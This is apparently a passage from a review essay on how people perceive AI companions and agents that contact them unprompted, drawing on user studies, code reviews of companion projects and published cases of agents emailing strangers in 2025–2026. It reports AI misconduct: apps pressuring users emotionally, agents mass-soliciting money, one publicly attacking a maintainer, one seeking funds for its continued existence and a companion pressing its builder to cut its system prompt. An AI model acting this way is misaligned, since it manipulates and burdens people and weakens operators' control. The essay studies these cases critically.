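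Day also lost trust because its prompt gave it a body and forbade it to identify itself as an AI, so it talked about making coffee and eating lunch. Five participants objected. One wished Day had said it couldn't eat, because the pretense broke her immersion. The study is therefore a poor test of whether an agenda alone harms trust, since Day also lied about what it was.

### Seeing the strategy

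After the month of chatting, each participant had a 40-minute interview in three stages. They first went through their own conversations and marked the moments that stood out, then read excerpts from other people's conversations with Day. The researcher waited until the last stage to show them Day's profile of them, its memories, its advice to itself and its goals.

All 22 participants saw their conversations differently after the discovery. Some felt empowered because they now understood Day's behavior and could imagine controlling it. Others were disenchanted, and one concluded that "Day was the mastermind of our conversation". A third reaction was indifference. One woman said that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. Yun and colleagues do not report how many people reacted in each way, and the groups overlapped. One man was glad that a strategy had kept Day from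 being a "wet blanket", but would have preferred not to know about it, because he might start looking for "hooks" in everything Day wrote.

The disenchanted reaction resembles the change of meaning in persuasion knowledge theory, because behavior that had seemed tactful now looked like a tactic. Half of the participants reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had believed that Day noticed their reluctance to have deeper conversations, then learned that this version of Day never had them with anyone.

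Even so, 16 participants credited Day with adapting to them, and people still said that it "wanted depth" or had "decided to move on". After the reveal, Day no longer surprised people, but they knew its goals. Their comments therefore fit the intentional stance a little better than Epley and colleagues' theory, although people also use such words loosely, as when they say that a car "wants" to turn left.

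It isn't clear which part of the reveal disappointed people. They learned of Day's goals and read a psychological profile of themselves at the same time, and such a profile could be disturbing even if the software had no goals. Showing some participants only the goals and others only the profile would have helped separate the two effects.

Yun and colleagues respond to the split by proposing what they call translucent design, or transparency on demand. Users could view and change a chatbot's current strategy and memories whenever they wanted, but the chatbot would not display them all the time. About half of the participants (12) had asked for this kind of control, such as being able to tell Day to stop probing when they were tired.

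The proposal suits users who would rather not know Day's conversational goals, but it offers less protection to those who don't suspect that it has any. One participant said he "had no clue" that Day had such goals, so he would have had no reason to look them up. The researchers did not test the design. For unprompted messages, a short visible statement of purpose that links to the details might work better, since recipients would know there was something to look up.

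### Reasons to write, in companions and assistants

Day's participants had to open the chat, but many companions can send messages while the user is away. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) compared how developers had set up twelve open-source agent projects: four companions, four assistants, one program meant for both purposes, and three components, such as memory stores, that developers add to other agents. The researchers read the code and prompts without running the programs, so the comparison doesn't show how the software behaves in practice.

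Companions and assistants work in mostly the same way. In both, a timer or a period of silence triggers the model, and the model's output partly determines what happens next. They differ in what counts as a good reason to contact the user.

The assistants' messages are supposed to be useful. In Sentient, a model judges whether a suggestion is worth sending based on the timing, the user's priorities and earlier suggestions. GAIA acts unasked only on reminders and tasks it is tracking, not on plans the user merely mentioned. The companions can send messages for the sake of the relationship alone. Miru can send a light greeting after a long silence or an unanswered message. According to its prompt, silence may signal restraint, and a long absence may signal coldness. N.E.K.O invites its user to play small games.

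A message that says "thinking of you" isn't meant to help with anything, so a user can't dismiss it as unhelpful the way they could a reminder. Feng and colleagues suggest that declining such a message may feel less like turning off a feature and more like rebuffing someone. An assistant's follow-up is timed to the task, whereas Miru's greeting is timed to what the user has or hasn't done. If the greeting arrives after a week's silence, the user can easily take the timing as a comment on their behavior.

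Some companions also generate an account of what they did between conversations. Each time the companion pulse runs, the model can explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if it rests, the program saves a short note about the episode and includes it in later prompts. The companion may then tell its user about its afternoon, which makes it seem to have a life outside their conversations. The assistant Sentient uses idle time to tidy its records about the user.

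### Whether a refusal holds

A developer can limit an agent's messages with a rule in the code, which blocks a message whatever the model produces, or with a rule in the prompt, which works only if the model follows it. Sentient's code holds notifications during quiet hours, and N.E.K.O's code pauses contact after the user says goodbye. GAIA's prompt instructs the model to stop without notifying anyone if a background run starts by mistake, but nothing in the code enforces this.

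One component, dylan-heartbeat, sends messages by default. When it wakes the model, the model has to write a specific marker to stay silent, and the program pushes almost anything else to the user's phone. An unwanted message may therefore mean only that the model left out the marker.

Four of the projects show how differently software can treat a user who says no.

| Software | Type | What follows a refusal | What makes it hold |
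|---|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O | Companion | A longer wait before the next game invitation | Code |
| Leon | Assistant | Fewer similar suggestions, with longer waits | Code, after a model decides that the reply was a refusal |
| GAIA | Assistant | An instruction not to repeat the offer | The prompt alone |
| Miru | Companion | An entry in the companion's notes on the relationship | The model's later use of those notes |

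Companions do not always handle refusals worse. N.E.K.O's limit on invitations is firmer than GAIA's, although it covers only games. Leon's approach looks strict, but it relies on a model to interpret the reply, and the model could mistake "maybe later" for a refusal or miss that it is one. Miru's approach is the hardest for a user to follow because it adds the refusal to a description of the relationship, and Feng and colleagues found no code that shows the user this description.

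Users can't tell from the conversation whether an agent has stopped making an offer because it has a rule against it or because its model has followed the prompt so far. An assistant that oversteps a stated limit can lose trust even when its work is correct, so relying only on a prompt to uphold a refusal puts both the user and the operator at risk.

### Who decides after the timer fires

Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. Nine had companions that could message them unprompted, and seven used scheduled wake-ups. Six had no programming experience when they started. By the interviews, they understood far more about why their companions messaged them than most people who receive messages from an AI do.

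One woman mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website without being asked. She took this as an attempt to find out what had once drawn her there, and was deeply moved that it had returned to something she had put aside herself.

The interviewer asked one interviewee whether knowing that a program had triggered the behavior would change her feelings. She said no. Although a program had woken the companion, she felt that it had "decided at that moment" how to use the wake-up. The central finding of the interviews is that people who had set the timer themselves still credited the agent with choosing what to do next.

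Dennett's distinction between relying on a thing's design and treating it as an agent helps explain this. She could predict from the companion's design when it would wake, but not that it would look up the school. To make sense of the search, she had to suppose that the companion was interested in something. The Monday mailing requires no such guess because its content is predictable. Whether the recipient could have predicted the content may therefore matter more to perceived agency than whether the timing is tied to a task.

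She also played a large part in the choice, because she had told the companion about the school, arranged for it to remember things and given it tools. Feng and colleagues warn that when developers, users and a model produce an outcome together, people may come to see the outcome as the agent's decision alone. That would be harmless for a website search, but less so if the agent had sent something embarrassing to the school.

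Participants could see a companion as an independent partner without believing that it was conscious. One said she knew that AI has no consciousness but that her companion felt more like a being with a soul. Another valued the companion's independent personality but allowed that it might be simulated. California's law on companion chatbots, passed in October 2025, focuses largely on making sure users know they are dealing with an AI. These builders already knew that and still experienced the agent as someone else.

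This experience shaped what participants built. One added a file for her companion's desires after she began to regard it as a partner. Another deleted much of her system prompt at the "strong suggestion" of her companion, which had called the prompt too controlling.

Participants who credited an agent with wishes of its own still did not trust everything it did. One required the agent to get confirmation before spending money. Another restricted her agent to reading files after it modified some on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. The participant who had built the file of desires rarely interfered with her companion's diary, but had the companion remove a forum post that revealed her occupation.

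These cases lead Feng and colleagues to a different view of transparency from the one based on Day. They argue that users need not see everything an agent writes for itself, but should always be able to inspect its records about them and any action that affects other people, such as a purchase, a public post or a message to a third party. This proposal is also untested. It lets the user check on the agent but does not help the person who receives the message.

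### A companion among colleagues

People who had not gone looking for a companion reacted much more coolly. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe a companion called Lita that wrote to nine of their colleagues, all IT consultants, on the workplace chat service Slack for about a month. Every three minutes, the program could generate a thought to share with each user, and a second check by the model then blocked most of these thoughts. Out of 57,038 candidates, Lita sent 441, fewer than one in a hundred. (These counts include one of the researchers, who tested it first.)

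Users replied within an hour to 22.4% of the messages that Lita sent unprompted, compared with 72.6% of its replies to them. This gap doesn't show that users resented being contacted, because someone who has just written to Lita is available and probably wants to continue, while an unprompted message may arrive during a meeting. The study had no version of Lita that only replied, so it can't show whether writing first changed how users felt about Lita.

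The questionnaire shows that a month of contact created little attachment. Six of the nine respondents described Lita as someone they didn't really know yet. When asked for a word to describe it, one chose "passer-by", another "a drifting ghost", and two "a pet". Most had spent less than five minutes with it at a time.

Ikeda and Ishikawa also asked whether people accepted what Lita claimed about itself. Only one colleague agreed that conversations had changed it and helped it grow. The others were right to be cautious, because the researchers later found that the mechanism for building up such changes had never worked. It split text into words at spaces, and Lita's notes were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. The same fault affected its notes on users' habits, and nearly three-quarters of its observations about how colleagues behaved were discarded. Colleagues still rated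 its memory of past conversations above the middle of the scale, since it did store and recall individual facts and they had no way to notice the lost observations.

### Commercial companions that want their users back

Commercial companion apps have subscriptions to sell, unlike a companion that someone builds at home. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), researchers created new accounts on five popular companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They followed a script, recorded what each app did and checked for notifications after 4 and 25 hours away.

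All five apps encouraged regular visits. Some gave daily rewards, and others sent notifications or expressed worry when the user had been away. Linky and Paradot gave users virtual currency for turning notifications on. Linky also sent many unsolicited messages without making clear whether they came from AI characters or other people, so its users have reason to be suspicious about who sent a message as well as why.

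Scientific American quotes Boine, a researcher who downloaded Replika to try it and two minutes later received a message that read, "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" Two minutes is too soon to miss anyone, so the message was clearly a tactic. It would have been much harder to dismiss after two weeks, even if the same routine had produced it.

The operator's motive is easier to establish than the effect on users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, notes that companion apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their revenue depends on how much people use them. The study examined how apps respond when users say goodbye. Many pressured users emotionally to stay, and users then sometimes engaged up to 14 times as much as they otherwise would have after a farewell, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely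 for you, remember?’* (2025).

That figure is the top of the range and applies to people who were still in the conversation. Someone who deleted the app from their home screen a month ago may find the same pressure easy to ignore. Rauh and colleagues stayed away for at most 25 hours, and they recorded what the apps did but did not measure how ordinary users reacted. Good evidence shows that companion apps try to bring absent users back, but these studies do not show whether the messages succeed with people who have really left, or how they affect trust.

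### Who took part, and what a stranger lacks

All ten builders were women aged 19 to 37, and nine were in romantic relationships with their companions. Feng and colleagues found them on a single social media platform and chose people whose posts described both a customized system and a lasting relationship. These criteria would have excluded someone who had set up a timer, found the messages mechanical and switched it off. The interviews therefore show that a person can understand the mechanism and still see the agent as choosing, but they do not show how common this is.

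It is also unclear whether the woman whose companion searched for the school loved the companion partly because it seemed to make choices, or saw a choice in the search because she already loved it. If the second is true, her reaction would be a poor guide to how people react to an agent they have no feelings for.

Day's participants were less committed, but they were mostly in their twenties, were recruited through personal contacts and received about $37 each. One participant shared more with Day than she normally would with an AI because she knew the study was about values.

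These studies also reveal little about how reactions change, which is the main reason to run a long study. Yun and colleagues did ask participants before and after the month whether friendship with AI was possible. Average agreement rose slightly, from 2.73 to 3.05 out of 5, while a few skeptics became more skeptical. But they waited until the end to explore whether Day seemed to have an agenda, so participants had to remember how it had seemed in the first week. Measuring perceived agency every few days would show whether the impression fades as messages become routine.

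A stranger's position differs most from the builders', because each builder both ran the agent and received its messages. The dataset maintainer has to wonder who set the agent running and whether that person is hiding something, which no builder had to do. If the maintainer sees the agent as making its own choices, this may only add a second party to suspect.

Shared history also changes the meaning of a message. The search for the school was touching because the companion had learned about it from her. An email from an unknown agent about a school the maintainer had once mentioned online would probably feel like surveillance. A builder can change her companion's permissions, but someone contacted by an unknown agent can only ask it to stop, without knowing whether any code will enforce the request.

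One builder, the woman with the school regret, went to great trouble to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals itself. She did not plan to read the letters because she wanted it to have some privacy. The companion used the tool only a few times, but she did not regret the effort. The study records what the correspondence meant to her, but not what the pen pals thought of it.

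## Emails from AI agents to strangers

Some strangers who have received emails from AI agents since late 2025 have published their reactions. These accounts are the most direct evidence of how people perceive first contact by an agent with its own agenda. In nearly all of them, the agent disclosed that it was an AI.

### A thank-you note to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for four decades of work. It signed as Claude Opus 4.5, the Anthropic model it ran on, and a notice under the signature disclosed that Pike was dealing with an AI system. Pike responded on the social network Bluesky with a string of obscenities and said he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. He attacked the people behind AI for spending trillions on equipment while having their "vile machines thank me for striving for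 simpler software".

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used data behind the operator's public website to trace the email. The agent belonged to AI Village, a project in which the nonprofit Sage gives several agents computers, email accounts and a broad goal. That week's goal was to "do random acts of kindness". The agent picked Pike third, after the designers of two other programming languages, and found his address in the record of a change to Go's code. It sent all three emails within half an hour.

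Pike had done nothing that day to prompt the email. The agent emailed him then because he was next on its list, but he had no way of knowing that. The kindness also served the agent's own goal. The agent marked the act of kindness as complete once its count of sent emails rose from 58 to 59, regardless of what Pike thought of the message.

Pike objected to the industry that made the sender. *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment* quotes his further complaint that companies had trained AI on data "produced in part by my own hands, without attribution or compensation". Given that grievance, the AI's detailed knowledge of his career may have made its thanks more insulting to him. His anger is not evidence of suspicion, because he knew an AI had written to him and did not suggest that it had a hidden motive.

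Willison sympathized, writing that thank-you notes from AI "can't possibly feel meaningful", and argued that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also noticed that some commenters blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. The agent had named its model more prominently than its operator, and these commenters assumed that the model's developer was responsible.

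According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of these emails. After complaints from Guido van Rossum, who also received one that morning, and the developer Dan Abramov, the agents began writing about consent and built a prototype for people who wanted to opt in. Adam Binksmith, who helped create AI Village, said reactions had been more negative than the team predicted. The team told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness* called Binksmith's response "breezy".

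The team had some warning, because its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks that autumn. Most of the emails contained errors, and most of the addresses were invented, so many reached no one. Binksmith acknowledged that the team should probably have changed the instructions then.

### Letters from agents about themselves

In late February 2026, Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who works on AI, received an email with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, the sender asked about a recent paper of his and disclosed in the second paragraph that it was a language model running as an autonomous agent. It wrote, "I'm not trying to convince you of anything," and explained that it was emailing him because the paper dealt with questions it actually faced.

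Shevlin was surprised and rather impressed. He called the message "a personal email that engaged with a very recent paper of mine" and wrote back. He did not take it as evidence that the model was conscious, since models learn to talk about consciousness from people who talk about it. Much like participants in the ChatGPT quiz, he thought the agent was quite sophisticated but did not believe it had feelings.

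Nearly a month passed before the operator came forward. Alexander Yue, a student at Stanford, had written the agent in 306 lines of code. He gave it web access, a lasting memory and a limited amount of credit, and told it to decide for itself "what it wants to do". Yue thinks it chose Shevlin's paper because the paper was recent and covered what the agent was already writing about. If so, the agent's reading determined when it sent the email. Yue warned against personifying agents too much, but he also said of this one that "it decided it was so interested in this paper".

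The agent could not read Shevlin's reply, perhaps because of an error. It had also written to researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who did not answer. After Shevlin posted about the exchange, other agents found the post and emailed him their own questions.

Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, drawing on New York Times reporting, describes two similar letters. An agent called Isabella Cognita, which ran on Claude Opus 5, wrote to Cameron Berg, who had published a paper on whether language models report having experiences. It offered to help with his research on "a class of question I have first-person access to". The other agent asked Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, to help pay for its continued existence. "The numbers are what they are," it wrote. "I wanted you to see them." Tom's Guide does not identify either agent's operator or report what Berg and Ord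 thought of the letters.

The letters to Shevlin and Berg offered something that an expert on AI might want, such as conversation or a new source of data. The agent that wrote to Ord asked him for money, presumably because its own funds were low. A low balance can give an agent a reason tied to its task for writing at a particular moment, but the recipient can't see or check the balance as they could an updated dataset.

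### Security findings from two agents

On September 2, 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first came from an agent called Tenner. Tenner wrote that its operator had given it a server, a wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It said it was barred from using the operator's identity, forging documents, getting around identity checks, or claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked.

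Tenner wrote in its email that over twenty hours, websites had turned it away before it reached any identity check. They used puzzles meant to exclude bots, bans on data-center IP addresses and minimum account ages. Tenner asked Schneier for nothing and wrote that it would rather he use the findings than fund them.

Tenner also complained about how websites treat a bot that admits to being one. It disclosed that it was an AI in the first line of everything it posted, but it wrote that "declared and undeclared draw the same 403", the code a server returns when it refuses access. It argued that every incentive in this design encourages bots to conceal what they are.

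A reader of Schneier's blog took this to mean that websites penalize honesty, which could teach AI systems to lie. That goes further than Tenner's evidence supports. If declared and hidden bots get the same refusal, a bot neither loses nor gains by being honest on those sites. Concealment helps only a bot that can pass as a person. Many sites may also want to keep out every bot, and a reliable label would make that easier. Still, the reader identified a real weakness in voluntary disclosure, since a capable agent has little practical reason to disclose that it is an AI.

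In the second email, the agent reported a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. Of 257 sites that required an application, eight had hidden or visible instructions meant to catch AI, such as telling bots to answer a sum. The agent disclosed that it was an AI and said it had not applied to any of the sites, because the application questions were there to catch AIs that pretended the questions were meant for them.

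Both agents wrote to Schneier because their own work had produced a finding, as in the dataset example, but he was not responsible for the websites and had nothing to fix. He was more amused than angry. He called the emails "vaguely coherent" and said that many humans also write to him with random security problems. When a reader suspected that a person might be pretending to be an autonomous agent, Schneier replied, "Possibly. Both of them read like AI speak."

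That reverses the usual suspicion that a machine may be posing as a person. Even when an email looks like an AI's work, readers may not be able to tell how much a person directed it. One other reader wanted to read more such emails, and another felt sad to see text that imitated a person so recognizably.

### How iLands gave agents a reason to sell

Many of the emails that journalists and researchers received in August and September came from one platform, iLands, where users create AI agents with their own names, personalities and memories. The agents can also contact people and have email addresses, depending on their permissions.

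Kaixin Tang, the founder, explained the platform's economy in a public post. An agent spends tokens whenever it thinks, replies or makes something. (These are units of iLands' currency, not the fragments of text that language models process.) A thousand tokens cover roughly $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average, and they can earn more by selling services. An agent that spent the average and earned nothing would last between

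3,000 / 230 ≈ 13 days and 10,000 / 230 ≈ 43 days.

A $20 sale, if the agent received all of it, would pay for another 87 days.

Codega (2026) writes in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* that AI agents earned little by selling to other agents, partly because a user who can create an agent doesn't need to hire someone else's. So agents looked for customers elsewhere. One of them, Yun, wrote to the news site Futurism that it had received no orders in 26 days and that its shrinking budget "makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me". In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, Tangermann (2026) objected to the emotional pressure and to Yun's profile picture, which seemed to show a child.

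Yun's situation was less desperate than it sounded. When an agent's balance reaches zero, it enters a state iLands calls Deep Rest, from which it can recover. At the time of Tang's post, about 0.6% of agents (173 of more than 27,000) were in that state. A recipient who knew only what Yun had written could easily think that refusing to pay would shut Yun down permanently.

Tang later said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. That may be true, but iLands had let its agents email strangers and had designed an economy in which they needed income, so an agent could have an agenda without anyone telling it whom to email.

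The operator is harder to identify, because a user creates an iLands agent but the company runs the system and controls its permissions. Recipients also disagreed about who stood to gain. Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, concluded that agents were selling to pay for their own tokens, not to make money for their creators. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, thought that users could in theory profit as well. A person deciding whether to pay an agent $20 would reasonably want to know who benefits.

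### Pitches prompted by a public post

On August 18, the founder of DB Pro, a program for working with databases, commented about it on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Thirteen days later, two AI agents each emailed the founder, who writes as JayJay and published both messages in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*.

Both agents disclosed that they were AI. Razzlo, from iLands, mentioned the thread, named several competitors and offered a research brief for $20, with "no follow-up spam". The other agent handled marketing for a company called Organ, which it said was run by the company's own agents. It had noticed that two customers switched to DB Pro from a rival product while DB Pro was offering 40% off, and it asked whether the discount was making up for a lack of distribution.

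JayJay thought the emails were relevant and preferred them to automated messages "dressed up as a note written by hand". But JayJay used Hacker News to talk to other people on the site and didn't consider a comment an invitation to send sales emails. JayJay worried that people would share less if every useful detail could attract a pitch. Personal details used to suggest that a sender had spent at least a few minutes on someone, JayJay argued, but an agent can produce a message that "looks like attention" with almost no effort.

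This is what Kelley's theory would predict if people infer sincerity from effort. Some discounting also seems to have occurred, because the comment gave JayJay an obvious explanation for being contacted. But JayJay still did not welcome the contact. The explanation showed that agents were searching public discussions for sales leads, and that became the main complaint.

Jonas Kgomo received a similar iLands email on September 8 about Caveat, a publishing tool that had appeared on Hacker News. The sender, Christopher, argued that Caveat's real competitor was not the one its marketing suggested. Christopher offered to write a short memo for a fee, said it was an AI, and added that "no is a complete answer".

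In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes being interested in an AI agent's email but unsure how to respond: "I still did not know what social convention applied." The email's criticism was specific enough to be worth considering, so it was harder to dismiss than ordinary spam. Kgomo points out that better emails may make the problem worse, since each one deserves a moment's attention and recipients don't have time for them all.

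These are the closest published cases to task-tied timing, but they match it only loosely. The agents had the task of finding customers, and a public comment gave them a reason to approach a particular person, but not clearly a reason to write on a particular day. After thirteen days, the timing would have been very weak evidence of why the agents had written, whereas a reply within the hour could have been strong evidence. JayJay knew the cause because Razzlo named the thread and the other agent quoted the comment.

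An article can also prompt an email. In late August, an agent called Kudzu wrote to the news site 404 Media to dispute the site's claim that there was no way to know whether an agent had acted autonomously, and offered itself as a counterexample. Its creator had told it to earn money, spent $147.17 on computing and received nothing back. Although the email gave a specific reason for writing, Koebler (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, found it "long, meandering" and senseless, and could not see why Kudzu thought the site would want to cover its failure.

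### The emails of September 2026

Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, received an email that resembles the dataset example more than most. Leo Ashford, an iLands agent, had found that one of Smith's web pages repeated a myth about the origin of the "404" error code. Ashford, which was selling research, explained the mistake and then described making such corrections as its job.

In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith describes such emails as "downright offensive", more like remarks from a "know-it-all" than help from a bot. Someone might react this way if an unrequested correction called their competence into question. Smith also objects on more practical grounds, because the agents were offering to do research for around $25 and Smith does research for a living: "These bots are trying to take work from me".

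Smith reported over a dozen emails in three days, although the article's introduction gave the number as half a dozen in two. favour_ilands (2026), itself an iLands agent, pointed out the discrepancy in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*. It concluded that the emails were real but their scale was unclear. It also distinguished itself from agents that "emailed strangers who never asked", and invited readers to email it claims to check.

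Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who writes about the moral status of AI, received even more. He told Koebler that, by his rough count, he got about 40 in the week beginning September 9, some within half an hour of each other. Nearly all opened by mentioning his research. Some only asked questions, such as whether an AI needs a body, but most asked for a donation or offered paid work.

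Razzlo's promise not to follow up would have done little for Sebo, because the next email could come from another of the platform's 27,000 agents. If 1% of them each wrote once to the same well-known researcher, he would get 270 emails, even though each agent could have considered itself restrained.

Tang apologized to Sebo and wrote that the burden on recipients was "just as real" even though nobody had directed the emails. He announced an unsubscribe option and said iLands was still reviewing limits on how often agents could write, controls to stop contact, and ways to keep several agents from approaching the same person. Koebler confirmed that, by September 15, the emails had a link that let recipients refuse messages from all of iLands.

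Some people complained even though they had received few emails. On September 11, an agent called Valdris asked Rascal, a site about tabletop games, to announce a short Dungeons & Dragons adventure it was selling for about $2.50. Valdris disclosed that it was an AI. Rascal's Codega called the adventure "utter garbage" and objected to AI-generated work taking up space that people could use. A colleague, who had missed the disclosure, replied to explain the site's policy against AI. Valdris recorded on its public profile that Rascal had "said no today".

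Valdris apparently accepted the refusal, but agents do not always do so. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is* recounts how Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain an open-source project, blocked an agent that had submitted code against the project's rules. The agent published an angry blog post naming him and calling him prejudiced. Six days later, someone claiming to be the operator said they had not told it to attack anyone. The blog's writer had received six emails from an agent within a minute, considered this "getting off lightly," and asked any AI agents reading to "leave people alone."

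### Volume, money or AI authorship

Reactions to the best-known cases seem to move from curiosity about the letter Shevlin received in February to anger at iLands in September, although Pike was furious two months before Shevlin was impressed. The recipients were also mostly different people, so the change may reflect who was writing about the emails as much as changes in the emails themselves.

*An AI Agent Emailed Me* describes a friendlier case, which helps test the possible explanations. Danjou, who works at a company in a related business, received a pitch from "Elif" for a tool that rates proposed changes to software, and replied to ask how many customers the tool had. Elif said there were none and disclosed that it was an AI agent working with a small budget from its operator, an AI researcher in Arizona. Danjou found the honesty "refreshing" and asked it to write again in a few weeks.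 Danjou kept talking to Elif despite knowing that it might have sent 500 such emails that day.

| Recipient | Emails received | What the agents wanted | Published reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pike | One | To thank him | Furious |
| Shevlin | One at first | A discussion of his paper | Impressed |
| Schneier | Two | To share findings | Amused |
| JayJay | Two | To sell research or marketing help | Mixed |
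| Kgomo | One described | To sell a memo | Interested but wary |
| Danjou | One, then a conversation | To promote a tool | Pleased |
| Codega | One pitch | Publicity for an adventure on sale | Scornful |
| Smith | Over a dozen in three days | To sell research | Angry |
| Sebo | About 40 in a week | Mostly money or paid work | Reported them without anger |

AI authorship can explain why some people object to even a single polite email. Pike had a grievance against the whole industry, and Rascal had a policy against AI-generated work. But AI authorship can't explain most of the differences in the table, because every sender was an AI and Danjou, Shevlin and Schneier did not much mind.

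A request for money does not reliably cause anger either, since JayJay, Kgomo and Danjou all received commercial pitches. The kind of request seems to matter more. Berg received an iLands email suggesting that whether a researcher like him would pay an agent for honest work was "an open question in your field". Tangermann reports that Berg called it "the first manipulative email I've gotten from an AI". Isabella Cognita's letter probably reached him earlier, and if so, he evidently did not consider it manipulative. Both messages came from AI agents and appealed to his research, but only the iLands email used that appeal to press him for money.

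Volume seems to explain the outcry in September better than the other two do, though Pike was angry without it and the 40 emails did not draw an angry public response from Sebo. Razzlo's offer to JayJay and Ashford's to Smith came from the same platform within two weeks of each other, cost about the same, disclosed the same thing and referred to something the recipient had published. JayJay received one such offer and was mostly thoughtful about it, while Smith received over a dozen and was furious.

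Another difference is that JayJay might have bought research, whereas Smith sells it. Smith gave both the number of emails and the threat to freelance work as reasons for being angry, and the published cases are not enough to separate their effects. Receiving many emails can also change what a recipient thinks of the first one. A personal remark about Sebo's research might have seemed flattering once, but by the fortieth email it would have looked like a standard opening.

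Few of these people seem to have been angry because they suspected a hidden aim. The iLands agents were often very open about needing money, and recipients disliked the pressure, the competition or the waste of time. JayJay and Danjou gave the agents some credit for disclosure, but it did not placate Pike or Smith, who objected to things the agents had disclosed.

### Proof of who authorized the contact

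Kgomo proposes that an agent that contacts someone should carry "a verifiable account of its delegation". The account would disclose that an agent is writing, who authorized it, what permission it has, and how to reach someone who can stop it or answer for its actions. One version would add a stamp to emails as mail servers pass them along, so that a recipient could trace the agent to a human. Kgomo presents this as an idea to try, and nobody has tested how recipients respond to it.

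With such a stamp, Shevlin would not have had to wait nearly a month to learn who had started the agent, and Pike's supporters would have had less reason to blame Anthropic. If the stamp verified more than a name, it might also have shown whether Schneier's correspondents were agents with operators or people pretending to be agents.

But it would not always be clear whom the stamp should name. In Berg's case, according to Tang, neither the company nor any human chose whom the agent on iLands should write to. A truthful stamp could name the user who created the agent and the platform that let it send email, but a recipient who read "authorized by" would probably assume that a person had approved that message.

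Kgomo notices the same gap in an email to Ord from Sam Ellis, an agent that introduced itself as a journalist investigating other agents' appeals for funding. Ellis wrote that a human reviewed its decisions about publication, but that does not mean a human had approved its email to Ord. A useful stamp would have to distinguish between permission to run an agent, permission to contact strangers, and approval of a particular email.

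Giving recipients a contact for stopping an agent helps only if that person can stop it. AI Village stopped its agents' emails by changing their instructions. Willison at first thought the team should have disabled the agents' email accounts, then realized that agents with open access to a computer could sign up for new ones elsewhere. The operator could always shut down the whole project, but short of that, recipients depend on the agents to follow an instruction. On a platform with thousands of agents, a stop request must also apply to all of them, as iLands' unsubscribe link now allows.

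The proposal does not solve the problem of unwanted attention either. Sebo would take as long to read forty stamped emails as forty unstamped ones. Proof of authorization does not show whether an email is relevant, whether the recipient invited it or whether the sender respects a refusal, and Kgomo accepts that these are separate questions. JayJay suggests the stricter rule that agents should contact only people whom their owners would have contacted personally. This would restore some of the effort that once limited the number of personalized emails, but recipients could not check whether an owner had followed the rule.

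Senders also need a reason to adopt the stamp, and honest operators would have one if email providers delivered stamped messages more reliably. But if recipients used the stamp to filter out every agent, operators who identified themselves would be at a disadvantage to those who did not. JayJay advised that an agent should reply on Hacker News, where it found the comment, but an honest agent may also have trouble doing that. When Tenner tried to post there, the site first refused its connection and later hid its posts from everyone else.

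### Recipients who left no record

The agents wrote to people who were easy to find, often people who had published something about AI. Such people are also unusually likely to publish an article about receiving such an email. Journalists have a professional interest in strange stories, and Smith had a personal stake in freelance work. These cases would not include a dataset maintainer who received a sensible error report, corrected the file and thought no more about it.

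Publishing a reaction can also bring more emails, as it did for Shevlin, and can shape how later recipients react. Codega had read the complaints about iLands before writing about Valdris. By then, pitches from agents were a familiar nuisance, and a single email could draw some of the anger that earlier ones had caused.

More recipients may have stayed silent than the published accounts suggest. Two of the three researchers who heard from Yue's agent never answered it. AI Village sent hundreds of thank-you emails, and the published accounts name three recipients who objected. If only 200 people received one, those three would make up 1.5% of recipients. The others may have been pleased, annoyed or unaware of the email, and their silence doesn't show which.

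Platforms could learn much more from their own records. iLands, for example, could count how many recipients replied, paid or unsubscribed, and compare people who received one email with people who received many. Those figures would miss anyone who deleted an email unopened, but would include people who would never write an article about it.
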